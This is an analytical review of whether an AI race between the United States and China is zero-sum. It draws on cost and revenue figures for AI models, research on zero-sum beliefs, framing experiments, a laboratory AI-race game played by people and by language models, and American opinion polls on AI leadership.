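Open models are often much cheaper to use. AISI found that, on cyber tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on tasks for which the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The difference is smaller when the American model is also cheap. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven tests and found it cheaper on five, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

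Low prices have not yet stopped the leaders from bringing in large revenues. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year. Z.ai, which makes GLM, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Even if that doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, Anthropic's revenue would be about 300 times as large. A lead of a few months in ability seems to bring a much larger lead in sales, although Anthropic also has advantages, such as access to chips, that have little to do with being first.

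The first developer's gains may not last. Cloutier and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and that some investors fear AI models will become a commodity, sold at little more than cost. Investors also seem to expect followers to earn far more than they do now. In July 2026 they valued Z.ai at $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. Chipmakers could do well whichever developer wins. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that Kimi K3 revived doubts about American developers' costly strategy, but that analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise.

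Revenue is also only part of the gains from AI. If a cyber task is worth $100 to a customer, the customer keeps about $85 of that at Opus 4.6's price and about $94 at GLM-5.2's, in any country. The winning company's advantage over its rivals is the difference in profits, which can be huge, but the winning country's advantage is smaller as long as its companies sell abroad, because much of the benefit goes to foreign users. A government that blocked those sales would keep more of the relative gain but give up part of the total.

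### If AI starts to improve itself

All these measurements come from a period in which people still direct most research and companies sell their best models, while the argument for dominance is about what happens after that period. Raschka's figures show no sign of leaders pulling away. The open model Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But if progress sped up, the same lag in months could mean a much larger gap in capability.

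Suppose two developers are three months apart and progress becomes ten times faster once AI takes over research. The leader then moves at the new speed for three months while the follower still moves at the old one. The table shows the gap between them in years of progress at today's speed.

| Time since the leader automated its research | 0 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
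| Both speed up tenfold | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The follower speeds up only threefold | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 7.75 |
| Both speed up tenfold, but progress stops after five years' worth | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

In the top row, the gap grows to 2.5 years of progress, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A comparison like Raschka's would find no change, because the follower is still three months behind by the calendar. The middle row shows what might happen if the follower were short of computing power, so China's shortage could matter more later than it does now. In the bottom row, the lead disappears within a year, so a country would have to act quickly to benefit from it militarily.

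Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The straight line on Epoch AI's index isn't enough to tell, because the index has no natural unit and a new training method has already changed the pace once. Models that work through a problem before answering have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Outsiders might not notice one developer pulling far ahead while it was happening. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, and a developer whose AI was doing its research would have more reason to keep its best model private than developers have now.

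A government can prepare without knowing how large the winner's advantage will be. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The goal is neither to win the race nor to slow it. If the strategy worked, a rival that reached AGI first would gain less from it, and the United States would have less reason to fear coming second.

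## Surveys of who thinks in zero-sum terms, and why

Some people expect one side's gain to be another's loss in almost any situation, so two officials could read the same data on AI leads and still disagree about whether the contest is zero-sum. The anthropologist George Foster called this outlook the "image of limited good" in the 1960s, after working in rural Mexico. The belief can be accurate in a village with limited land and little new technology, where a family that gets richer may well have done so at its neighbours' expense. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, suggest that people may keep the belief after the economy has changed, because cultural traits tend to last.

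### How researchers measure the outlook

Most researchers measure zero-sum thinking by asking people how far they agree with a few statements. The World Values Survey, which uses the same questions in dozens of countries, has a ten-point scale that runs from "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone" to "People can only get rich at the expense of others". Chinoy and colleagues use four statements about ethnic groups, income groups, citizens and non-citizens, and countries that trade with each other.

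In *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, a review of the research, Davidai and Tepper (2023) distinguish a general zero-sum outlook from a zero-sum belief about one domain. For example, someone could believe that a stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy without thinking that life in general is zero-sum.

Zero-sum views on different subjects are only loosely related. In the American survey, the correlations between answers to the four statements ranged from 0.29 to 0.57, so one answer accounts for between 8% and 32% of the variation in another. Democrats were more zero-sum than Republicans about trade, income and ethnic groups, but less so about non-citizens. A person's general outlook would therefore help only a little in predicting what they think of AI.

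Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Tolkin (2022) cites a finding that Americans are more likely to say that China getting richer makes America poorer than to say that America getting richer makes China poorer. In a zero-sum contest, both statements would be true. People who accept only the first may be expressing fear of China rather than a view of how economies work.

These questions measure whether respondents think one side's gain causes the other's loss. They don't measure whether respondents would mind a rival gaining more, so none of them captures Grieco's k, a state's sensitivity to the gap between its rival's gains and its own.

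### Growth, migration and slavery

Joanna Różycka-Tran and colleagues (2015) asked people in 37 countries how much they agreed with statements such as "Successes of some people are usually failures of others". On average, people in poorer countries agreed more strongly. Davidai and Tepper write that countries with stronger zero-sum beliefs spend a larger share of their budgets on the military, even after researchers allow for some other differences between countries.

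Zero-sum beliefs may result from poverty, but they could also keep a country poor. Jean-Paul Carvalho, Augustin Bergeron and colleagues explored how the beliefs could have this effect in a 2023 paper, using a theoretical model and data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If people expect success to bring envy or accusations of witchcraft, they have less reason to work hard.

Comparing people within one country removes some of the differences between countries. Chinoy and colleagues surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between 2020 and 2023, asking about their parents and grandparents and their own beliefs. They combined each person's answers to four questions about zero-sum thinking into an index, shown in the table on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score is 51, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, is 21. The differences in the table are adjusted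 for characteristics such as age, education and political party.

| Family history | Difference in zero-sum score |
|---|---|
| One step up in relative income since the parents' generation | −2.2 |
| Respondent immigrated | −4.1 |
| Parent immigrated | −2.9 |
| Grandparent immigrated | 0.1 |
| Enslaved ancestor, Black respondents | +2.0 |
| Enslaved ancestor, White respondents | +14.4 |

The first row uses steps on a five-step scale from "far below average" to "far above average". Only upward moves seem to matter. People whose families had moved down the scale did not clearly think in more zero-sum terms than those whose families had stayed level. Chinoy and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

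The researchers think migration reduces zero-sum thinking because immigrants to the United States typically prospered without making their neighbours poorer. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 also thought in less zero-sum terms, even after the researchers accounted for immigration in the respondents' own families.

Slavery was a system in which one side gained at the other's expense. Black respondents scored nearly 5 points higher on zero-sum thinking than White respondents with similar incomes, education and politics. Among Black respondents, having an enslaved ancestor made little further difference, perhaps because slavery and the racism that followed affected all Black Americans. Also, 44% did not know whether they had one.

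The much larger figure for White respondents, whose answers could refer to indentured servitude or the Holocaust, is harder to interpret. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, so they would score high on the zero-sum index and might also be more likely to report an enslaved ancestor. Chinoy and colleagues say their core results held up in tests with different wording, but a difference seven times as large as the one among Black respondents still warrants caution.

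Economic growth in childhood may also matter. Young Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, and they grew up when incomes in the poorer half of the population were rising more slowly. Age alone could explain this, so Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey to compare people of the same age who grew up in economies with different growth rates. An extra 5 percentage points of annual growth over a person's first 20 years was associated with a zero-sum score about 1.9 points lower on a 100-point scale. That is a small difference for so much extra growth, since an economy growing at 5% a year is more than two and a half times as large after 20 years.

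*Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (2025), which uses answers from 207,171 people in the same survey, finds that age and generation each have an effect. People become less zero-sum as they get older, and today's older generation is less zero-sum than today's young people. If AI brought rapid growth, children who grew up with it might be slightly less zero-sum as adults, but that would come too late to influence the officials who must decide whether to race.

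### Threat, scarcity and status

Researchers can't assign family history at random, so they need other evidence of what causes zero-sum beliefs. Davidai and Tepper identify threat, scarcity and a lack of careful thought as causes that can act much faster than growth or migration.

In one experiment, people who received dire economic forecasts began to think in more zero-sum terms. People can also imagine scarcity, as when they assume there is a fixed amount of work and that every job an immigrant takes is one a citizen loses. People who assume the same about AI would expect each task a machine takes over to leave less work for humans, although it is an open question whether AI will create enough new work. Inequality may have a similar effect. Davidai (2023) found that people who perceive more inequality are more likely to think that one person can get richer only at others' expense.

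Feeling threatened can make people think in more zero-sum terms, even when the danger isn't real. Negotiators who expect a competitive opponent are more likely to see the negotiation as zero-sum than those who expect a friendly one. High-status groups become more zero-sum when they think their position is at risk, which may be why some studies of race and gender find stronger zero-sum beliefs among White people and men. But Chinoy and colleagues, who measured zero-sum thinking in general, found weaker zero-sum beliefs among White people.

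Status, unlike wealth, is zero-sum because it depends on rank. If China takes first place in AI, the United States loses it, even if every American becomes richer and healthier. A government that wants above all to be first therefore has a zero-sum goal whatever the technology does, and a poll question on whether a country should lead in AI is about rank as much as gains.

The most relevant experiments concern how Americans see China. According to Davidai and Tepper, Americans often believe that China gains at their expense, but are less likely to believe that it gains at the expense of countries they have no stake in. When researchers affirmed America's advantage over China, participants became less likely to see US-China relations as zero-sum.

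This fits Lieshout's argument that states are more sensitive to gaps when the contest is close. It suggests that reports of a Chinese model catching up would make Americans see AI in more zero-sum terms, and that reports of a long American lead would calm them. But nobody can honestly tell both countries that they are ahead, and a message that reassures Americans might alarm people in China.

A sense of competition may increase zero-sum thinking even without a threat. Tolkin found that thinking about sports, which few people find frightening, has this effect. Calling AI development a race might do the same, though a race between countries is also threatening. Experiments that give the same game different labels test the effect of a label more directly.

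People think in less zero-sum terms in negotiations among several parties than in those between two. Davidai and Tepper attribute this to the extra thought needed to work out what each party wants. Snidal also expected rivalry to ease as the number of states grew, but because of their incentives rather than how carefully they think.

### Seeing a loser in a fair trade

People can wrongly see even shopping as zero-sum. In experiments on "win-win denial" by Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil, participants read about economic transactions and judged whether the buyer and the seller ended up better off, worse off or the same. They thought buyers were less likely to benefit than sellers.

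If a customer pays $20 for a shirt that is worth $30 to her, and the shop bought it for $12, she gains $10 and the shop gains $8. Someone who looks only at the money sees the shop $20 richer and the customer $20 poorer, and so mistakes the sale for zero-sum. Davidai and Tepper report that people make this mistake less often about barter, which suggests that money is part of what misleads them.

Participants did better when prompted to consider that people have different priorities and preferences. In other studies in the review, asking people to think about longer-term effects reduced zero-sum beliefs about company profits and international trade. People with formal training in economics are also less likely to see trade and immigration as zero-sum, although people who already don't see them that way may be more likely to study economics.

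These remedies work by helping people see gains they had overlooked. They could help an official who counts the benefit of an AI medical tool to Chinese hospitals but forgets what the American seller earns. They are less useful for judging the sale of an advanced chip to a company that works with the Chinese military, because the sale could harm Taiwan or the United States even though both buyer and seller may gain.

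Unlike in the shirt example, we don't know the right answer for transformative AI, because nobody knows yet how much of the gains the winner will keep. Careful thought could therefore lead someone to a more zero-sum view. For example, a person who had assumed that AI would spread like electricity might change their mind after working through the argument for a decisive strategic advantage.

### People against machines

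Several studies link zero-sum thinking to AI, but they concern people and machines, not rival countries. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis asked in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology* whether people think technology gains autonomy, the ability to start and carry out actions independently, at the expense of their own. They ran two surveys with representative samples, three experiments and a field study on social media, with 39,004 participants in all. Most respondents believed this, and the belief made them more reluctant to adopt new technology.

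The belief that there is a fixed amount of autonomy to share out can be mistaken. Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis (2023) point out in earlier work on the same question, *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products*, that a product that works by itself can free its owner from chores. In the larger project, challenging the belief and aligning the technology's goals with those of its users both reduced the reluctance.

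Identity may matter as much as control. Across ten studies, Wang (2026) found in *Defending Human Identity* that people with zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI resist AI because they see it as a threat to what makes them human. They respond by denying that it is competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and weaker when the task was dangerous.

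At work, a zero-sum outlook may limit the benefits people get from AI. Zhang, Ma and Qian (2026), in *Devoured AI benevolence*, surveyed 313 employees of six Chinese internet companies three times over four weeks. Employees who thought the AI systems they used cared about their interests later reported thinking more about how to do their work well. This link was about half as strong among employees with a strong zero-sum outlook. These employees were no less likely than others to see the AI as well-meaning, so the outlook did not simply make people suspicious of it. The study can't establish cause, and it measured the outlook with a single question about how the employee's organization viewed success.

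A general zero-sum outlook could encourage people to believe both that AI gains at humanity's expense, which would be a reason to slow AI development down, and that China gains at America's expense, which would be a reason to speed AI development up. Chinoy and colleagues found something similar in American politics, where zero-sum thinkers tend to favour both redistribution, a left-wing cause, and tighter immigration limits, a right-wing one. They also tend to support spending on national defence, though the researchers did not establish why.

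### From the public to the people in charge

No survey appears to have measured both people's general zero-sum outlook and their views of AI competition between countries. The closest source is a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment* (2025) argues that the American response to China and its AI company DeepSeek is partly due to zero-sum thinking, which the Chinese threat amplifies. That is consistent with the experiments on threat, but the post has no measurements of its own.

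The samples are also a poor match for the people who decide AI policy. Senior officials are usually older and better educated than the public, and in the American survey both characteristics generally went with less zero-sum thinking. But their jobs require them to look for threats, and Davidai and Tepper report that high stakes make people think in more zero-sum terms. These influences have opposite effects, so we can't assume that officials think like the public, and we can't estimate their scores by adjusting the public's.

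A government may also be wrong about how its rival thinks. Across 12 studies with 2,615 participants, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) found that people consistently overestimate how much others think in zero-sum terms. If officials make the same mistake, each government will underestimate the chance that the other would hold back, which can be enough to cause a race even when both would prefer that neither raced.

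People who see a contest as zero-sum sometimes avoid it instead of competing harder. UBC Psychology's *New research* describes a study in which people who saw competition as zero-sum were more willing to use cut-throat tactics but also more inclined to avoid competing at all. A company that sees the AI race this way could leave the industry, but a government would be affected by a rival's superintelligence whether or not it took part in the race.

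## Experiments on what makes people compete or cooperate

Surveys can't show whether calling something a contest changes what people do, so researchers test this by having people play the same game for the same money while varying what the game is called. In the best-known example, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had 48 male American college students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called it the "Wall Street Game" for some students and the "Community Game" for others.

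*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports that the Community players cooperated about 35 percentage points more often, and cites an earlier account in which they cooperated more than twice as often. Together, these figures imply cooperation rates of at most about 35% under "Wall Street" and 69% under "Community". The researchers had picked students whose peers considered them likely or unlikely to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who did.

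A second study, with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, had a similar result. The trainees expected more cooperation in the "Kommuna Game" than in the "Bursa Game" (*bursa* is Hebrew for stock exchange). Their flight instructors, who made predictions but did not play, expected no such difference. People outside a contest may therefore underestimate how much its name affects the participants.

### Does a name change what people want or what they expect?

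"Community" might make people more willing to help a partner, or it might make them expect the partner to cooperate. Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues tried to separate these explanations in experiments in Stockholm, published in 2012. One of the colleagues, Mollerstrom (2013), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, also reports them in full. The payoffs were in Swedish kronor, with the player's own payoff first:

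| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 50, 50 | 5, 80 |
| **Player defects** | 80, 5 | 20, 20 |

For someone who cares only about money, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. But a player who would feel bad about exploiting a cooperative partner might value the 80 kronor at only 35. For that player, the game is a stag hunt, and they should cooperate if they think their partner is at least 50% likely to do so. A name for the game that raised this estimate from 45% to 55% would change the player's choice without changing what they wanted.

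The researchers' best test was to let one player see the other's choice before responding, so that this second mover didn't have to guess what the partner would do. If the name "Community" makes people want to cooperate more, second movers should return cooperation more often when the game has that name. If the name only changes what people expect their partner to do, it should make no difference to second movers.

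When about 228 students chose at the same time as their partners, 44.9% cooperated if the game was called the Community Game and 26.4% if it was called the Stock Market Game. When 272 students later played in turn, the name made no significant difference to first or second movers. Mollerstrom and her colleagues concluded that names mainly affect beliefs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiment had about 68 second movers under each name, so it could have missed an effect of up to roughly 17 points, almost as large as the original one. The students who took turns also came from a later year group, after the 2008 financial crisis, which might have changed how they reacted to the words "stock market".

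Another of their tests doesn't fit the simplest version of the belief explanation. The researchers replaced the partner's decision with a computer's, programmed to cooperate as often as real players had under the same name. A player who cared only about the chance of cooperation should have responded to the name as before. Instead, cooperation was similar under the two names, at 28.7% for "Community" and 26.8% for "Stock Market". The researchers favor the explanation that people want to be generous to a partner who is also generous, and they can't judge a partner's character from a computer's choice.

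If a game's name does affect play by changing what players expect of each other, calling AI development a race could make rivals increasingly distrustful even if neither becomes greedier. The turn-taking result suggests that letting rivals see each other's actions might help, because the name seemed to matter less once a player could see what the other had done.

### How reliable the effect is

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists eleven experiments on labels. Among those that give a figure, the largest effect is the 35 points found by Liberman and colleagues, whose study was one of the smallest. Another experiment found a difference of 9 points in the opposite direction. Effects tend to be weaker in games with more than two players.

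The same paper reports a new experiment with 188 people in Zurich. In groups of four, each person received 20 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In a single round, the game's name made almost no difference to contributions or to what people expected from others. But over ten rounds with changing partners, people contributed an average of 11.2 points under "Community" and 7.4 under "Wall Street", although the gap was only 1.4 points at the start.

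The label's effect therefore seemed to build up as people saw what others did. Most of the difference came from people who had already shown, in a separate test, that they cared about others' payoffs. Their contributions fell from 76% to 67% of their points under "Community" and from 49% to 29% under "Wall Street". However, each name was used in only two sessions, and players in a session influenced one another, so chance could have played a larger role than the reported significance tests suggest.

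In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more under the label "Wall Street" than under "Community", but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the belief explanation even though the label had the opposite effect. In *Gender differences in social framing effects* (2013), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues found that women in a one-round prisoner's dilemma were highly sensitive to the label and men were not.

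Two other findings are closer to the choices governments face. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when told that a game represented "international negotiations" rather than "economic bargaining". In *Games as frames* (Ockenfels and Schier, 2019), people who had first played trust games, in which one player can profit by betraying another, were more pessimistic about cooperation in the next game than people who had first played stag hunts. They had received no feedback, so bad experiences could not explain their pessimism. Officials who spend years planning for betrayal might bring the same pessimism to a new negotiation, though neither experiment studied officials.

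### An AI race in the laboratory

Most of these games have nothing to do with technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a game designed to resemble an AI race. People recruited online played in pairs, each as a company competing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

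In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more at once:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner, or each tied player, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who played unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of losing everything.

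The data did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected less unsafe play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. People who chose riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to play unsafely.

The rules may help explain the first result. If a rival plays safe for nine rounds, a player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins the whole prize, for an expected 103 points if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 if it is 90%, so raising the maximum barely reduces the incentive to make that move.

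The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early data. Its members played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than either of the other groups, but the samples also differed. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In an analysis that accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

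The next table shows two other patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han found, as changes in the log-odds of an unsafe move, with standard errors in brackets. A change of 0.61 would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

| What went with an unsafe move | Main exploratory model | Preregistered type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.61 (0.19) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| Being one step further behind, when both had just played safe | 0.30 (0.15) | 0.29 (0.15) |

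The first row applies to players whose own last move was safe. In the main model, the 95% range for the effect of a rival's unsafe move is 0.23 to 0.98, which would raise a 50% chance to between 56% and 73%. In the preregistered type of model, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe overall than others, the estimate is less than half as large and the range just includes zero (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The estimate of 0.30 is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it falls to 0.24 and loses significance if the model leaves out each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead is instead associated with more unsafe play. A simpler model that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of race position. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because unsafe moves put players ahead,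 so many leaders were already inclined to play unsafe.

The researchers caution that these associations do not show that one move caused the next. They still recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment can't show whether such policies would work, because it varied only the maximum risk. Every player had a rival, read the same competitive instructions and knew that the runner-up would get none of the prize. The study therefore does not test what people do when they expect to share the gains.

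The risk also differed from the one in most models of an AI race, where a catastrophe harms everyone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so players had no reason to fear a rival's accident.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. This table compares the rates for six of the seven models with those for people over the first five rounds.

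| Player | Unsafe moves | What best predicted the next move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Each model's play was much less varied than people's. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half its games fitted none of the patterns, and its rival's last move was a weak predictor of its own.

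Some models also responded to the risk level far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and did so 54% of the time when it was 90%. Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling models that they were risk-seeking instead of cautious raised their unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

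It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Researchers should therefore be wary of using models as a quick and cheap substitute for human players, even when a model's average matches people's.

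### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people race less when they expect the runner-up to do well. The closest evidence comes from earlier tournament experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people in these experiments often took more risks when more of the prize went to the winner. Those tournaments did not combine a repeated race with a choice about safety.

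A direct test could keep the AI race the same and change only how the 100 points are divided. The next table gives the expected payoff from one unsafe move in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe. Playing safe in every round is worth 59.

| Runner-up's share | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 25 | 84 | 80 | 77 |
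| 40 | 70 | 66 | 63 |
| 50 | 60 | 56 | 54 |

Sharing reduces the temptation to race at every level of risk, but when the risk is 60% or 90%, the temptation disappears only if the split is nearly equal. If real players held back at a share of 25, they would be more cautious than the money alone would explain. If they kept racing at 50, they might care about winning for its own sake.

A second version would change what players believe about the payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves. The researchers could draw the runner-up's share at random and keep it hidden until the end. They could show one group real past races in which the runner-up mostly did well, and the other group real past races in which it mostly got nothing. Both groups would know that the examples were selected, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive them. Any difference in how the groups played would then come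 from their beliefs about the payoffs.

Before the first move, players would estimate the runner-up's share and the chance that their rival would play unsafe, and they would earn a bonus for accuracy. Their answers would show whether a winner-take-all view makes people more suspicious of their rival as well as more eager to win. Mollerstrom warns that asking people for their beliefs can change their behaviour, so a randomly chosen half of the players should skip these questions.

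In a further condition, one player would move first and the other would see the result. If expecting a shared prize makes people play more safely only because they trust their rival more, the effect should disappear among second movers, as the effect of the Community label did. If it also reduces their own desire to win, second movers should still play more safely when they expect a larger share. In another condition, both players could lose their earnings after a setback, as they would in a catastrophe.

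First moves would give the cleanest comparison, because nobody has yet reacted to a rival. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in first moves would require about 390 people in each group, compared with roughly 100 to 140 in the July study. Pham and colleagues describe a version for language models in which some companies' executives believe that rivals gain from mutual restraint and others believe that rivals gain only at each other's expense. They report no results for it. This design would show whether changing people's beliefs about the prize leads them to give up a chance of winning it, whereas poll-based framing experiments measure which policies people say they support.

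## Polls on whether the public wants its country to win

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In the survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

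Two polls from 2025 seem to show Americans much keener for their country to win. For RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10 that spring. Of these, 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. Gallup ran the other poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

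The three polls' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers to the stronger ones gives 77%, close to the figures in the other two. About three-quarters of Americans would like their country to lead in AI, and roughly four in ten care a great deal about it.

Pew also asked which country is ahead. In the next table, each party includes people who lean towards it.

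| Group | Leading is extremely or very important | China is ahead | The US is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 36% | 12% |
| Republicans | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| Democrats | 34% | 43% | 9% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 41% | 7% |

Democrats and women are more likely than Republicans and men to think China is ahead, but less likely to put great importance on leading. So believing that the US is behind doesn't seem to explain why some groups care more about winning, although group averages can't show how individuals combine the two views.

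Age makes a bigger difference than party. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% say it is extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Another poll published in June 2026 found almost the opposite view of who is winning. The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, reports that just over half of the Americans saw their own country as the dominant AI power. Futurism reports that 51% of the Americans chose the United States, 24% chose China and 25% didn't know.

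The answer options may be part of the explanation. In the Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire, respondents could say the two countries were about equally advanced, and 18% did. Public First's three figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a tie. But if everyone who chose a tie in Pew's poll had picked the United States instead, 30% would have put it ahead, still fewer than the 36% who chose China. The word "dominant" may also make people think of the size of American technology companies, and "advanced" of the quality of the technology. The samples could also differ.

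A quarter to a third of Americans are unsure which country is ahead in AI, so many probably have no settled opinion for a poll to measure. American models have kept a lead of some months over Chinese ones.

### Wanting to lead without seeing a zero-sum contest

None of these questions measures whether people think China's gains from AI would be America's losses. Some might want the United States to lead because they believe the runner-up will lose out, but others might want it because they expect good jobs, trust American companies more on safety, or feel national pride.

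The age differences suggest that zero-sum thinking and wanting one's country to lead in AI are separate attitudes. Chinoy and colleagues found that young Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, yet in Pew's survey they care much less about winning. If a general zero-sum outlook were the main reason for wanting to lead in AI, young Americans should care more about winning than older ones.

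Pew came closer to asking who gets the gains when it asked how AI would affect the gap between rich and poor countries. It found that 51% of respondents expected AI to widen the gap, 7% expected it to narrow the gap, 16% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. The gap could widen while both rich and poor countries gained, so expecting it to widen isn't a zero-sum view. Expecting a wider gap doesn't seem to make people more eager for their country to lead, either. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect one (60% to 45%) but attached less importance to American leadership.

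People can also want their country to lead in AI while working with others. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop AI, 42% favoured working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies and 14% wanted the country to work independently. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% against 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work independently.

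Americans want joint gains even with a rival like China. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos. Most respondents saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance, but they also wanted to keep a strong trading relationship and reduce tariffs. People who thought every Chinese gain was an American loss would have little reason to want that trade.

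RAND tried to separate enthusiasm for AI from fear of China by asking respondents how familiar they were with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars. Those who said they were more familiar gave American leadership a higher rating, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. Familiarity made no clear difference to how concerned people would be if China became the leader. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead so that it can benefit from a promising technology, while their concern about Chinese leadership reflects their view of China in general.

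The second inference is better supported. If people are equally worried about China whether they know a lot or a little about AI, their worry probably doesn't depend much on that knowledge, and explaining the technology to them may not reduce it. The data don't fully support the first inference. People who know more about AI might value leadership because they have thought about the technology's military uses, and RAND didn't ask for reasons in either question.

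### What people would give up to stay ahead

Respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that their country should lead. In other polls, they have to choose between leading and being careful, and several of those polls come from organizations with an interest in the result.

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates more cautious AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members stand to lose work to AI, paid for a poll reported in March 2026 in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026). Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). In June, the communications firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered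 voters whether the country should move quickly or carefully.

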